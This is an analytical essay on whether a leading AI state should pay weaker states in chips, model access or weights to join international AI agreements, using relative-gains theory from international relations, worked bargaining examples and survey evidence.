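# Paying weaker states in AI capability: relative gains and the balance of power

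## What is the problem with paying weaker states in AI capability?

Since 2023, researchers have proposed several kinds of international agreement on advanced AI. Some would have a group of countries build the most capable systems in one joint project. Others would have states accept common safety rules, or leave frontier development (the building of the most capable general-purpose models) to somebody else. Most of these plans ask some governments to give up more than they would get by default, so their designers have to offer something in exchange. They usually offer AI, in the form of chips, the use of models, or training for engineers. The offer makes sense, but AI can also add to a country's economic and military strength, so a government that provides it may be strengthening a competitor.

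Suppose the United States plans a joint frontier AI project and wants a mid-sized ally to join it and close its own national AI programme. The ally has some good researchers, one large data centre and a model about a year behind the American ones. Its government offers to close the programme in return for a fixed yearly supply of advanced chips and the same access to the joint project's models that American agencies get. Here the United States is the *leader*, the state furthest ahead in AI. The ally is a *laggard*, a state behind the leader, though a rival can be a laggard too. The chips and model access are a *side payment*, something of value that one state gives another in return for accepting an agreement it would otherwise refuse.

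Payment may be needed because an ally's own AI programme, even if mediocre, insures it against Washington changing its mind and supports a domestic industry. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) describe the problem more generally in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). All states may gain from common rules, yet a state with a weaker AI sector may stay out if it fears that membership will hold that sector back.

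AI capability is the obvious form of payment because it is what the ally is giving up. Money would be more flexible, and Dennis and colleagues note that a recipient may therefore value cash above goods of the same price. But the ally can use money to buy advanced chips only if someone will sell them, and the few firms that supply them are subject to government export controls. The leader also already has AI capability to offer, and once a developer has paid to train a model, each extra user costs it comparatively little.

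The leader is reluctant to pay weaker states in AI capability because the same data centre can serve a hospital system or a military planning staff. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have only a narrow window to pull ahead. A government that believes this will be cautious about sharing infrastructure, and a realist would tell it to ask who gains more from the deal as well as whether both sides gain. As AI becomes more strategically important, a side payment in AI becomes more valuable to the laggard, but the leader becomes less willing to make it.

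### What a leader can hand over

Four terms cover most of what one state might give another. *Compute* means the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. *Weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model. *Model access* is permission to use a model that runs on machines its owner controls, often through an API (an interface that lets other software send requests to the model). *Know-how* means the methods, skills and experience needed to build and use AI systems.

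Dennis and colleagues sort the options into three kinds, which follow the stages of the AI business from inputs to products to profits.

| Kind of sharing | Examples | Attraction for the recipient | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development resources | Compute, technical talent, data, information about training methods | It can build systems of its own | Each resource is worth little without the others; more actors could build dangerous systems |
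| Access to AI systems | Applications, APIs, openly released models | It avoids the cost of research and training | Misuse; poor internet and electricity supply in many countries |
| Financial proceeds | Cash transfers, shares in AI companies, a global fund | It can spend the money on anything | Companies' duties to shareholders; disputes over who distributes the money and to whom |

This scheme works well as an inventory, but it is less useful to a leader worried about power because it does not separate payments by how much control the giver keeps. It puts APIs and openly released models in the same row, although a provider can close an API account and nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Compute payments differ in the same way. A cloud provider can raise, lower or end a customer's allowance, while chips in a foreign warehouse stay there. A *revocable payment*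 is one that the giver can stop or take back after making it, and the first and second rows each mix revocable and irrevocable payments.

Dennis and colleagues see the dependence of AI resources on one another as an obstacle, because a shipment of chips does little for a country without engineers, and useful sharing may therefore require several transfers at once. The same dependence may reassure a leader, since sharing a single resource would be fairly harmless if the recipient lacked the others. But a laggard with plenty of engineers and too few chips gains a great deal from chips alone.

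The report also separates three motives for sharing. The first is economic growth and development in poorer countries. The second is technological self-determination, meaning a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology without undue outside control. The third is geopolitical and covers what leading states want for themselves: adherence to safety standards, less racing, stronger collective security, and partners who will back them on matters such as export controls. Side payments mainly serve the geopolitical motive, but the laggard that receives one may care most about self-determination. These motives conflict because dependence on the leader's technology gives the leader influence, which the laggard wants to avoid. Dennis and colleagues observe that if the leader promises benefits and later breaks the promise, the recipient could be worse off than if it had never planned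 around them.

Transfers have been small so far. The US Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI pledged $100 million for capacity building and wider access in developing countries. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the US Export-Import Bank authorised just under $8 million to finance foreign purchases of American AI. Sums like these would not persuade a government to close a national AI programme.

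### The laggard's alternatives

How much a weaker state can ask for depends on what it could do without the deal, and most states could do little. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, November 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, puts the United States at about 75% of global AI compute, China at 15% and the European Union at 5%.

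These shares are based on data that the research group Epoch AI gathered on clusters of AI chips as of May 2025. A newer estimate on Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page, which uses customs records and China's own production, is similar, with 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ending up in the United States and about 10% in China. The shares are more trustworthy than the absolute counts. The memo's chart for October 2025 shows the equivalent of 231,000 Nvidia H100 chips in China, whereas Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips that smugglers alone had brought into China through 2025 is 660,000. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also notes that a machine's location does not determine who uses it, since many owners rent theirs out over the internet. A country with few data centres may therefore use more compute than the shares suggest, although others set the terms of that use.

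Abecassis and colleagues describe the result as a choice between dependency and weakness. If a state adopts American or Chinese systems, the supplier could copy its data, hold back the best models, raise prices or cut off service, as happened to foreign users of some American models in June 2026. A state that avoids foreign systems to protect itself falls behind in productivity, science and military operations.

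They propose that mid-sized AI powers build frontier models together. They project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion by 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading cluster will cost about $20.6 billion. Almost none of these countries could sustain that spending alone, but a group perhaps could. They also count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. That count overstates the talent available for the plan, because it includes people who left long ago for American companies and may not want to return.

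A bigger weakness, which the memo acknowledges in its notes, is that the necessary chips are in practice American products. The leader therefore has some control over the laggard's best alternative to a deal. It could try to withhold chips instead of paying for cooperation. That might work with a weak and isolated country, but it works less well with states that supply the leader.

### Two proposals that rely on side payments

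The idea of paying for participation with AI goes back at least to *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). They described a "Frontier AI Collaborative", an international partnership that would acquire or develop advanced models and offer access to states that agreed to stricter regulation or to limits on military AI. They also recognized that the more widely such a body spreads general-purpose models, the more likely dangerous capabilities are to spread with them, and that somebody may copy the weights.

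*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), whose title echoes Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, proposes a more explicit bargain. Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes. They would also share the benefits of safe systems, especially with states that would otherwise miss out. Finally, they would coordinate, using export controls and other tools, to keep non-members from undercutting the arrangement.

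O'Keefe treats benefit-sharing as compensation for the burdens of the other two commitments, which makes it a side payment in the sense used here. It could be subsidised access to models, help in adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, training and other capacity-building, or cash. Recipient states would have a large say in the choice. A state that broke the plan's rules would risk losing frontier hardware and software. The United States and its allies could make that threat because, on O'Keefe's figures, they account for more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain.

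The plan's weak point, as O'Keefe acknowledges, is that a recipient might leave the agreement and keep the compute and weights it was given. Benefit-sharing therefore has to empower the recipient and still survive its defection. These aims conflict because the payments that do most for a state's independence are the ones it can keep using after it leaves. O'Keefe says that technical and political tools to reconcile the two aims may be crucial to the plan, but does not claim to have such tools.

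Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes the joint project as a partnership of the US government, its allies and the leading Western companies. It is modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, in which a partner country's contribution determines its tier, and its tier affects how much technology it receives and when.

Belfield counts three advantages for Washington in bringing in allies and companies:

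- They would share the cost, which could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.
- They hold resources that the United States needs. The Netherlands and Taiwan have critical parts of the chip supply chain, Britain and Canada have talent, and Canada, France and Scandinavia have cheap energy.
- The structure of a joint project brings benefits of its own. It would have a clear lead over any competitor, more people would examine risky decisions, and an adversary would have less reason to fear a surprise attack, since a president could hardly prepare one in secret with so many partners involved.

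Including partners also has two drawbacks. The first is that partners want a share in decisions and benefits, which the United States may not want to give them. Belfield expects that Washington would make the decisions and consult the others, who could still object or leave. The second is that every additional partner gives spies another way in. Belfield would reduce that risk by keeping the clusters on American soil under American security services.

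The resources allies bring also give them bargaining power. If Washington shut them out, they could threaten to withhold chip-making equipment and talent and to build their own project. Belfield doubts they would follow through, because the East Asian allies depend on American defence, but thinks the threat is credible enough to help them get decent terms.

Under the plan, allies could use the joint model through a central API, or the project could send the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each country, under monitoring to prevent copying and dangerous modification. Allies may well prefer the weights, which are much harder to take back than API access. The partnership would also absorb competing projects without banning them. It would get the newest chips first, perhaps exclusively for a time, and members could have the older generation afterwards. A laggard that gave up its own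 frontier effort would therefore receive good hardware, but always older than the partnership's.

### An ally that may become a rival, and a rival that is one already

Discussions of these payments often conflate two worries. One is that a payment to a friendly state does no harm today but may outlast the friendship. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommends that the United States keep working with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia on secure data centres, with safeguards so that neither overtakes the American lead in compute. The safeguards allow for the possibility that these partners become competitors. Being able to revoke the payment removes much of this worry, because the leading state can wait and see how the relationship develops.

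A friendly recipient can also pass the payment on to a rival, willingly or not. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) advise Washington to use chips as leverage for deals with "geopolitical swing states" and also to do more against smuggling to China, and they are right to pair the two. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with large-scale smuggling, and its median estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of all the compute in China.

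The other worry concerns a laggard that is already a rival, which in practice means China. The leader cannot wait to see how a rival behaves, because it may put the payment to hostile use from the first day. Even a revocable payment can do damage before it is revoked, so the leader must judge the payment's military value at the time of transfer.

The proposals cover this case in much less detail. O'Keefe leaves open whether membership should extend beyond democracies. Dennis and colleagues suggest that an extremely dominant United States might share some benefits with competitors, on strict conditions, to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests were safe, but they expect greater political and security obstacles in this case. Belfield rules out membership for adversaries because of the risk of espionage and theft, but would offer them redacted risk assessments, test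 results, and evidence that the partnership was not hiding a training run.

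## When does it matter that a partner gains more?

An ally that closes its AI programme in return for American chips expects to gain from the exchange, and so does the United States. A state's *absolute gain* is how much better off it is than it would be without the agreement. Its *relative gain* is how much more or less it gains than its partner. Through the 1980s and early 1990s, scholars of international relations argued about whether governments care about absolute or relative gains. They mostly had trade in mind, but their question of when a partner's success becomes a danger also applies to a leading AI state that offers chips to others.

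### The realist argument

*Realism* is the school of international relations that explains state behaviour as a search for security in a world with no authority above states. Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) contains the best-known statement of why realists worry about unequal gains. If two states cooperate and split the proceeds two to one, the state with the larger share can spend the difference on weapons and use them against its partner, with no higher authority to stop it. An insecure state therefore has to ask who will gain more, even when both will gain. Waltz thought that states also avoid cooperation that makes them dependent on others, which gives a laggard a reason to hesitate before giving up its own AI programme for access to someone else's.

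Liberal scholars of the 1980s accepted that no world government exists but still expected states to cooperate a good deal. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, describes their work, known as neoliberal institutionalism, as a cluster of arguments about whether and how states can cooperate for mutual advantage without one. These scholars worried about cheating, since no court can punish a state that breaks an agreement. Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane argued that states can often overcome this problem if they expect to deal with each other again, because a cheater then loses the benefits of future cooperation.

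Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, replied that the liberals had misunderstood realism. A state may trust its partner to keep every promise and still walk away because the partner is gaining more. The liberal models left this out, since they assumed that each state looks only at its own returns. Grieco wrote the realist alternative as a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own gain from a deal, W is its partner's gain, and k measures how much the state minds a gap between the two gains. U is the deal's value to the state after allowing for that gap. If having no deal counts as zero, the state accepts when U is above zero.

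If a state gains V = 4 from a deal and its partner gains W = 7, the gap is 3. A state with k = 0.5 subtracts 1.5 from its gain, values the deal at 2.5 and signs. A state with k = 1.5 subtracts 4.5, values the deal at −0.5 and refuses, even though it gives up an absolute gain of 4. The break-even point is k = 4/3. If the partner adds a cash transfer of 1, the state gains 5 and the partner gains 6, which narrows the gap to 1. The state with k = 1.5 then values the deal at 3.5 and signs.

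| Sensitivity to the gap (k) | Value of the deal without a transfer | Value after a transfer of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 4/3 | 0 | 3.67 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 3.5 |

A small payment has a large effect because each unit raises the recipient's gain by one and narrows its gap with the payer by two. To a state that gives the gap a weight of k = 1.5, one unit of cash is worth four.

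Grieco expected k to be higher towards an old adversary than towards an old ally, higher in security matters than in economic ones, and higher for a state whose power is declining than for one on the rise. He also expected it to be higher when the partner could more easily convert its gains into capabilities, or into influence on other issues. These factors conflict when an American government bargains with an ally over AI. The partner is friendly, which lowers k, but the goods are about as convertible as any that states trade, which raises it. Grieco held that k stays above zero even between allies, since nobody can be sure that an alliance will last.

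Concern about gaps also makes cheating more tempting, even where honest cooperation would give both sides the same. The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma, and *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2025), a political scientist's essay on this debate, gives typical payoffs. Two players who cooperate lose 1 each, and two who defect lose 5 each. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other player loses 10. Suppose they play repeatedly, and each permanently stops cooperating once the other defects. Cooperation can last if both players value each round at least 20% as much as the one before it. Applying Grieco's formula to the same payoffs raises the threshold to 60% at k = 0.5 and 80% at k = 1.5, because a lone defector now also benefits from its partner's loss. So a leader and a laggard that worry about relative gains need more patience, or better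 monitoring, to keep even an equal bargain.

### Why it matters that the payment is capability

In this account, the state that gains less is the one that worries, so its partner compensates it with side payments. Knowt's *Anarchy and Cooperation Among Nations*, a study guide to Grieco's argument, gives the example of the European Monetary System, which tied several currencies to a system led by the German mark from 1979. Ireland and Italy received subsidies for joining, which narrowed the gap in gains. West Germany had no reason to fear that Ireland would use the money against it.

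A cash payment looks just as harmless for the payer. Suppose the leader is the partner that gains 7, and that it has the same k of 1.5. Because it likes being ahead, it values the deal at 11.5 before the transfer. It values the deal at 7.5 afterwards, so it still wants the deal.

Capability can be different because the recipient's gain from a payment may bear little relation to the giver's loss. Suppose a payment reduces the leader's gain by 1 and raises the laggard's by 6. The leader now gains 6 and the laggard 10, and at k = 1.5 the leader's valuation falls to exactly zero. If the payment were worth any more to the laggard for the same loss, the leader would refuse. Access to a finished model fits this description fairly well, since providing it takes little from the leader and can help the laggard a lot. That makes AI attractive as a side payment, but it also means that a payment that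 eases the laggard's worry about relative gains can give the leader the same worry.

The formula is also a poor guide when the two states start far apart, because it compares what each gains and leaves out what each already has. Grieco elsewhere followed the older realist Hans Morgenthau in holding that states regard a division as fair if it roughly preserves their prior balance of capabilities. The two standards can conflict. Suppose the United States and the European Union hold shares of AI compute of roughly 75 and 5, and a joint project adds 16 units on the same scale. A split that preserves the balance gives the United States 15 and the Union 1, and a Union with k = 0.5 would value its share at −6 and refuse. An even split of 8 each leaves no gap in gains, but it cuts the American lead from fifteen to one to about six to one. A leader and a laggard could therefore both worry about relative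 gains and each sincerely believe that the other was asking for too much.

Grieco also concluded that states unsure who will gain more should prefer agreements they can leave easily. Neoliberals, by contrast, expect states to want durable agreements, because the prospect of a long relationship discourages cheating. In an AI bargain, a revocable payment gives the leader an easy exit. The laggard may well want a durable agreement, because it has closed a programme that it could not quickly restart.

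### The price of using force

Grieco's formula assumes that states care about gaps in gains. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, derived the same behaviour without that assumption. In Powell's game-theoretic model, each state wants only to do as well as it can over the whole game. The states first decide how far to cooperate, and one may later use force against the other, with better odds if it has gained more in the meantime. If fighting would do little enough damage, a state turns down a deal that favours its partner, because it expects to lose more in the later stage than it gains in the earlier one. It accepts the same deal if fighting would do heavy damage, because the partner could not then profit from using its advantage.

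The same relative gain can be safe or dangerous, depending on how much a rival would lose by fighting. Suppose a rival has an even chance of seizing something worth 100. If its losses from war would be 55 whether or not it won, attacking is worth −5 on average, so it does not attack. A trade deal that raises its chance of winning by two percentage points, to 52%, changes that figure to −3, so the deal is safe. If its losses would be only 51, the same deal changes the figure from −1 to +1 and makes an attack worthwhile.

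Powell's model includes many of the liberal and realist predictions as special cases, which suggests that the two schools were often describing different circumstances. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* goes further and argues that the debate was badly posed, because each school assumed a preference and then presented the assumption as a finding about behaviour. Realists also traced the concern with relative gains to the absence of world government, but that absence is constant, so it cannot explain why the concern varies a great deal between pairs of states and over time. Following a later article by Powell, the essay treats the concern as an effect of the security environment, including whether military technology favours attack or defence.

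The essay also borrows the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner's more radical claim that all gains are relative, because states bargain over goods they can divide, such as territory, and a larger share for one is always a smaller share for the other. This holds for borders and for a fixed supply of advanced chips. It applies less well to the use of a model, since an ally's access does not stop the leader from using the same system, provided there is enough computing capacity for both. But the leader fears losing a military advantage, which is relative by definition.

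For a leader weighing a payment in AI, what a state would lose by using force matters at least as much as the size of the payment. Nuclear weapons make conquest ruinous between the largest powers, so on Powell's logic these powers should be fairly relaxed about who gains more from trade. But a state with an advantage may still be able to extract concessions by threats, or attack another's networks at little risk to its own soldiers. If AI lets states coerce each other in such ways with little loss to themselves, gaps in AI capability will matter even between states that would never invade each other. Among allies that neither threaten nor fear one another, Powell's model gives little reason to refuse a payment just because the recipient gains more. The reason would have to come from what the recipient might do if relations later worsened, a problem James Fearon addresses in his work on bargaining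 over the sources of power.

### How many states are competing

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, assumed, as realists do, that states care about relative gains, and asked how much cooperation this would prevent. It would prevent a lot between two states. If both care only about the gap between them, anything one wins the other loses, so they have nothing to agree on. The effect weakens with more states, because a state that loses ground to its partner may be gaining ground on everyone else.

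In Grieco's example, suppose a state compares its own gain with the average gain of all other states. With only one other state, the deal that gives it 4 and its partner 7 is worth −0.5 at k = 1.5, as before. With an outsider that gains nothing from the deal, the others' average gain falls to 3.5 and the deal's value rises to 4.75. With two such outsiders, the value is 6.5. The value rises even though k stays the same, because the state gains more than each outsider.

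Snidal also found that a concern with relative gains harms cooperation less when the original situation is not a prisoner's dilemma. For instance, two governments that both want a common technical standard have little reason to abandon it once they have chosen it. When there are many states, refusing to cooperate is also risky, because competitors that cooperate with one another will pull ahead. If a leading state denies chips to an ally out of caution, the ally may turn to another supplier or pool its resources with other mid-sized powers.

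This result supports payments to allies, but it relies on an average that treats every state as equally worrying, while governments fear some states more than others. If the leader fears only its partner, the outsiders should drop out of the calculation, and the answer returns to −0.5. Snidal allowed that relative gains may still shape the pattern of cooperation when a few states dominate. The United States and China dominate AI compute, which is close to the two-state case, so the theory gives much weaker support for a payment to China than for one to Canada.

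Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993) debated the models directly in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*. Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument. He considered Powell's model constructive but said it left out other reasons states are sensitive to gaps in gains. Powell defended working from different assumptions about what states want and what constrains them. Snidal gave a further proof, without the assumptions Grieco had objected to, that relative gains matter less as the number of states rises. By the end, Powell and Snidal both presented their work as drawing on realism and neoliberalism, so the disagreement had narrowed to which conditions matter most.

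Mosher's *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases* (2003) argues that Snidal's result rests on two implicit and inaccurate assumptions, one of them about how states measure a relative gain. The choice of measure matters for AI. If each side receives one unit of compute, a leader with 75 units grows by 1.3% and a laggard with 5 grows by 20%. The two sides gain equal amounts, but governments that compare growth rates will see the laggard catching up.

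### When an ally's gain helps

In all of these models, a partner's gain is harmless at best. Joanne Gowa argued that it can be an advantage. Trade lets a country use its labour and capital more efficiently, so the government can move some of them into the armed forces. Gowa called this a *security externality*, a side effect on national security that traders do not take into account. Trade therefore makes an adversary more dangerous, but it also strengthens allies, who are supposed to fight on the same side.

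In Grieco's formula, this means that k can be negative. With k = −0.5, the deal that gives a state 4 and its partner 7 is worth 5.5 to the state, more than its own gain. Grieco ruled out a negative k because allies may defect. Gowa also took that risk seriously, and in *Bipolarity, Multipolarity, and Free Trade* (1989) expected the benefit to be more secure in a world of two blocs, where an ally has no alternative. With several great powers, the ally has other options, so investing in its strength is riskier.

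An ally's gains in AI can make the leader safer, so the argument supports paying allies more strongly than it would if their gains were merely harmless. If a laggard such as Britain or Japan uses American chips to improve missile defence or find flaws in shared software, Washington gains some security without paying for all of it. But if the ally uses the chips to compete with American firms in export markets and contributes nothing to the common defence, the United States has strengthened a commercial competitor and got little protection in return.

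### What allies have done

The American experience with allies suggests that governments mind when a friendly state gains more, although they seldom end cooperation because of it. In *Cooperation among Nations* (1990), Grieco tested the realist theory on the trade codes that came out of the Tokyo Round in 1979. The codes dealt with non-tariff barriers, such as product standards or government purchasing rules that keep out foreign goods. The United States and the European Community were close military allies with a large common interest in trade, but some codes worked much better than others.

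According to Knowt, the usual liberal explanations did not explain the outcomes well. Small groups should cooperate more easily, but the code on government procurement had the fewest members and only mixed success. Advanced democracies should cooperate well, but the code on subsidies failed even though it had as many of them as the code on customs valuation. The Community made large absolute gains from the codes on procurement and technical barriers, but it resisted deeper cooperation because it wanted to limit a gap that it thought favoured the United States.

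That last case is the most important for Grieco's argument and the hardest to interpret. In Knowt's account, the Community received more information and more contracts than it gave, so its fear of an American advantage must have rested on other gains or on what it expected deeper cooperation to bring. Grieco suggested further research into how states agree on measures of their gains. States bargaining over AI will need that research because they have no settled way to compare a thousand chips with a year of model access. The test also covers only a few codes and mostly one pair of partners, so it can show that relative gains sometimes limit cooperation between allies but gives little evidence of how often.

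By the late 1980s many Americans saw Japan as an economic threat, even though the United States was still responsible for much of its defence. Michael Mastanduno's *Do Relative Gains Matter?* (1991) examines American policy towards Japan on fighter aircraft, satellites and high-definition television, and finds clear signs of concern about relative gains in the policy process in all three cases.

The aircraft case is the closest parallel to an AI payment in this literature. In 1988 the United States and Japan agreed to develop a fighter, the FSX, from the American F-16. Critics in Congress and the Commerce Department objected that Japan would use the American know-how to build up an aerospace industry. The new Bush administration reopened the terms in 1989. It obtained about 40% of the production work for American firms and restricted Japan's access to sensitive software source code, the part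 of the technology that would have taught Japan most. The deal then went ahead, so the worry about relative gains changed the form of the payment but did not stop it.

In the satellite case, the United States pressed Japan to open government purchasing to foreign suppliers. In television, officials and companies voiced the same fears about Japan, but the administration would not fund a domestic competitor, largely because senior economic officials disliked industrial policy. Concern about a partner's gains therefore affects policy only if the people who hold it win the argument at home. Mastanduno's cases all involve one ally, Japan, in a period of unusual anxiety about it, and its gains looked more commercial than military. Washington might react more strongly to an ally with a capable AI programme of its own, or more calmly if it needed that ally against China.

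In *Power Politics and International Trade* (1993), Gowa and Edward Mansfield used 80 years of data on trade between major powers, beginning in 1905, to estimate whether alliances affected trade after allowing for the size of the economies and the distance between them. Allies traded substantially more with each other, and the effect was stronger when two blocs dominated the world than when there were several great powers. Both results match Gowa's theory but do not prove it, because countries on good terms may both trade more and form alliances for reasons unrelated to security externalities. Still, this is the broadest evidence available, and it indicates that governments treat an ally's gains and an adversary's gains differently. In Grieco's and Mastanduno's cases, governments worried about allies' gains but kept cooperating with them.

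### Trading with an enemy

Peter Liberman showed in *Trading with the Enemy* (1996) that governments have often kept trading with states they expected to fight, contrary to the simplest version of realism. Britain went on trading with Germany before 1914 while the two countries raced to build battleships. In the 1930s the United States sold oil and scrap metal to Japan, which was already at war in China, and did not cut off the oil until the summer of 1941.

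Liberman's explanation is close to Snidal's. There were several great powers in both periods, and a state that gave up trade with one of them would have fallen behind the others while its rival bought elsewhere. The Cold War had two dominant powers, and the United States and its allies instead limited strategic exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. Competition in frontier AI looks more like the two-power competition of the Cold War, so Liberman's cases give only weak support for paying China in AI capability.

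These governments' trade with their enemies shows that they tolerated a rival's gains, but it doesn't show that they were wise to. American oil fuelled the fleet that attacked Pearl Harbor. Yet oil is fairly safe to sell to a doubtful partner, because it runs out and the seller can refuse the next shipment, whereas a rival that has learned to train better models keeps that ability after an embargo.

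### What voters mind

A leader also has to defend its payments at home, and several experiments have tested how ordinary people react when a foreign country gains. Rousseau (2002), in *Motivations for Choice*, asked students at four American universities, and separately members of the public in Virginia, about a trade agreement that would bring the United States small gains and another country major ones. Each respondent read about one of four countries, and support was higher when that country was Russia or Canada than when it was China or Japan.

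Japan was a treaty ally and Russia was not, so respondents cannot simply have been sorting countries into friends and enemies. They may have been thinking of economic competitors. *Motivations for Choice* also found that the weight people gave to relative gains depended on their beliefs, the opponent and the situation. Many preferred an equal division, and some cared about relative gains when they could win something but about absolute gains when they faced a loss.

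Richard Herrmann, Philip Tetlock and Matthew Diascro tested more factors in *How Americans Think About Trade* (2001). Their twelve scenarios varied how the gains were divided, whether the partner was an ally or an enemy, and whether it was rich or poor. Respondents most favored trade restrictions when the United States lost ground to a wealthy enemy. This fits Grieco's expectation that sensitivity to a gap in gains is higher towards an adversary, and does so more directly than Rousseau's results.

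Mutz and Kim (2017), in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, used a larger and more representative sample. They surveyed 3,170 Americans about their general attitudes in October 2013, then asked 2,350 of them about a specific trade policy in December. Depending on the version, the United States gained jobs and the partner lost them, the partner gained jobs and the United States lost them, or both countries gained. The number of jobs also varied, up to 1,000.

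Respondents cared a great deal about their own country. Support was 69% higher when the United States gained jobs than when it lost them, and only 22% favoured a policy under which one American lost a job and 1,000 foreigners found one. But as long as the United States gained, the average respondent did not mind whether the partner gained too. Support in these two cases was 2.78 and 2.74 on a four-point scale, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance.

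The average combined opposing preferences. People who scored high on social dominance orientation, a preference for hierarchy between groups over equality, liked the policy better when the partner lost, while people with low scores preferred that both countries gain. About half of the sample had earlier described trade as helping one country's jobs at the expense of the other's, and these respondents also favoured the version that hurt the partner. Mutz and Kim conclude that many Americans think a policy deserves support only if it puts their country further ahead.

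The experiment is a limited test of relative gains because the version with the largest American advantage also asked respondents to approve of foreigners losing their jobs. Some respondents may have liked the advantage but disliked the harm, and these reactions could cancel out in the average. The experiment also didn't name the partner, so its result doesn't show how voters would react to a payment to China. Quek and Yeung (2026) study the rivalry between the United States and China, using experiments that capture how the two sides respond to each other. They regard the trade war as a hard case for de-escalation because concern about relative gains is so prominent there, and they distinguish concessions that return less than a country received from those that return more.

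In a check at the end of Mutz and Kim's survey, respondents thought the United States had gained less when its partner also gained, even though the number of American jobs was the same. This is the study's most practical result for a government that wants to pay an ally. A leading state that advertises how much its allies are getting from a joint AI project may persuade some of its own voters that their country got a bad deal.

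## What happens when the payment itself makes the recipient stronger?

A government that pays another in AI capability will have to bargain with it again once it is stronger. The recipient may then ask for more, or leave the deal and keep what it has received. Several formal models of bargaining show when this ruins a deal and when it hardly matters.

### Payments that leave power unchanged

The most encouraging result for a leader comes from *Coasian Bargaining in World Politics*, an undated working paper by Kennard, Krainin and Ramsay. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that parties who can bargain freely and pay one another will reach an efficient arrangement. In the paper's model, one state proposes a policy and a payment. The other state accepts or takes its outside option, which is whatever it would get without an agreement.

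If states can't pay each other, a strong state can use its power only to get a policy it prefers, even when that policy harms its partner more than it benefits the strong state. If they can pay, they choose the policy with the largest combined benefit and use payments to divide the gains. Power then affects who pays and how much, but not which policy they choose. Suppose that closing a national AI programme costs a laggard 30 and is worth 50 to the leader. The laggard closes it for a little over 30 if its bargaining position is weak and for nearly 50 if it is strong.

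Kennard and colleagues give a real example from trade. After the World Trade Organization ruled against American cotton subsidies in 2008, the United States kept the subsidies and agreed to pay Brazil $147 million a year.

The result holds only if both sides value each unit of payment equally, neither runs short of means to pay, each knows what the other would accept, and outside options stay fixed. The states must also keep their word. Kapstein (2025) notes in *Side Payments in World Politics* that side payments work only if they are credible, which requires binding agreements, and asks how anyone could enforce these between states. Cash for Brazil meets most of these conditions, but advanced chips change the recipient's outside options, because a country that has them can do more without the agreement.

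The working paper considers a shift in power that has an outside cause. One state's outside option improves in a second period, and the amount it can pay its partner beforehand is limited. A small shift changes nothing, and extra payments can offset a somewhat larger one. If the shift is larger still, payments reach their limit and the states settle for a worse policy. Past a final threshold, they always fight. The rising state pays in this model, whereas in an AI bargain the leader pays and its payment makes the laggard rise, so a bigger payment also means a bigger shift.

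### Bargaining over a source of power

Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, built a model of this problem. Two states bargain over territory, and the land a state holds today adds to its military strength tomorrow. Compute could take the place of land. Each round has four steps:

1. One state, the proposer, holds a share x of the territory, and the other, the responder, holds the rest.
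2. The proposer demands a new share, y.
3. The responder accepts or goes to war. The proposer would win that war with probability p(x), which depends on the old division because it has had no time to turn new land into strength.
4. After a war, the winner keeps everything for good, and both sides bear a cost. If the responder accepts, both enjoy their new shares for one period, and the next round starts with the odds at p(y).

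The responder has the weaker bargaining position, since it can only take an offer or fight. It accepts if fighting now is worth no more to it than one period of peace followed by the chance to fight later at the new odds. In symbols, for a responder that is neutral about risk:

(1 − p(x)) / (1 − δ) − c ≤ (1 − y) + δ × [(1 − p(y)) / (1 − δ) − c]

The responder's cost of war is c, and the whole territory is worth 1 per period. The discount factor δ is the present value of one unit received one period from now. At δ = 0.9, an income of 1 per period forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10.

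For example, suppose the territory is worth 100 a period, each side holds half, a war reduces the responder's payoff by 50, and a state's chance of winning equals its share of the land. Fighting now is worth 500 − 50 = 450 to the responder. If the proposer demands 50.5%, accepting is worth 49.5 this period plus 0.9 × 445 afterwards, also 450 in total, so the responder accepts. If the proposer demands 55%, accepting is worth only 405, so the responder fights.

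If land had no effect on military strength, the responder would have accepted the demand for 55%. So a state bargaining over a source of power gives up much less at a time, in this example a tenth as much. But in the next round it faces another demand too small to be worth a war. Fearon calls this "salami tactics", a phrase he takes from the economist Thomas Schelling. In the example, the responder loses half a point each period until, after 100 periods, it has nothing left.

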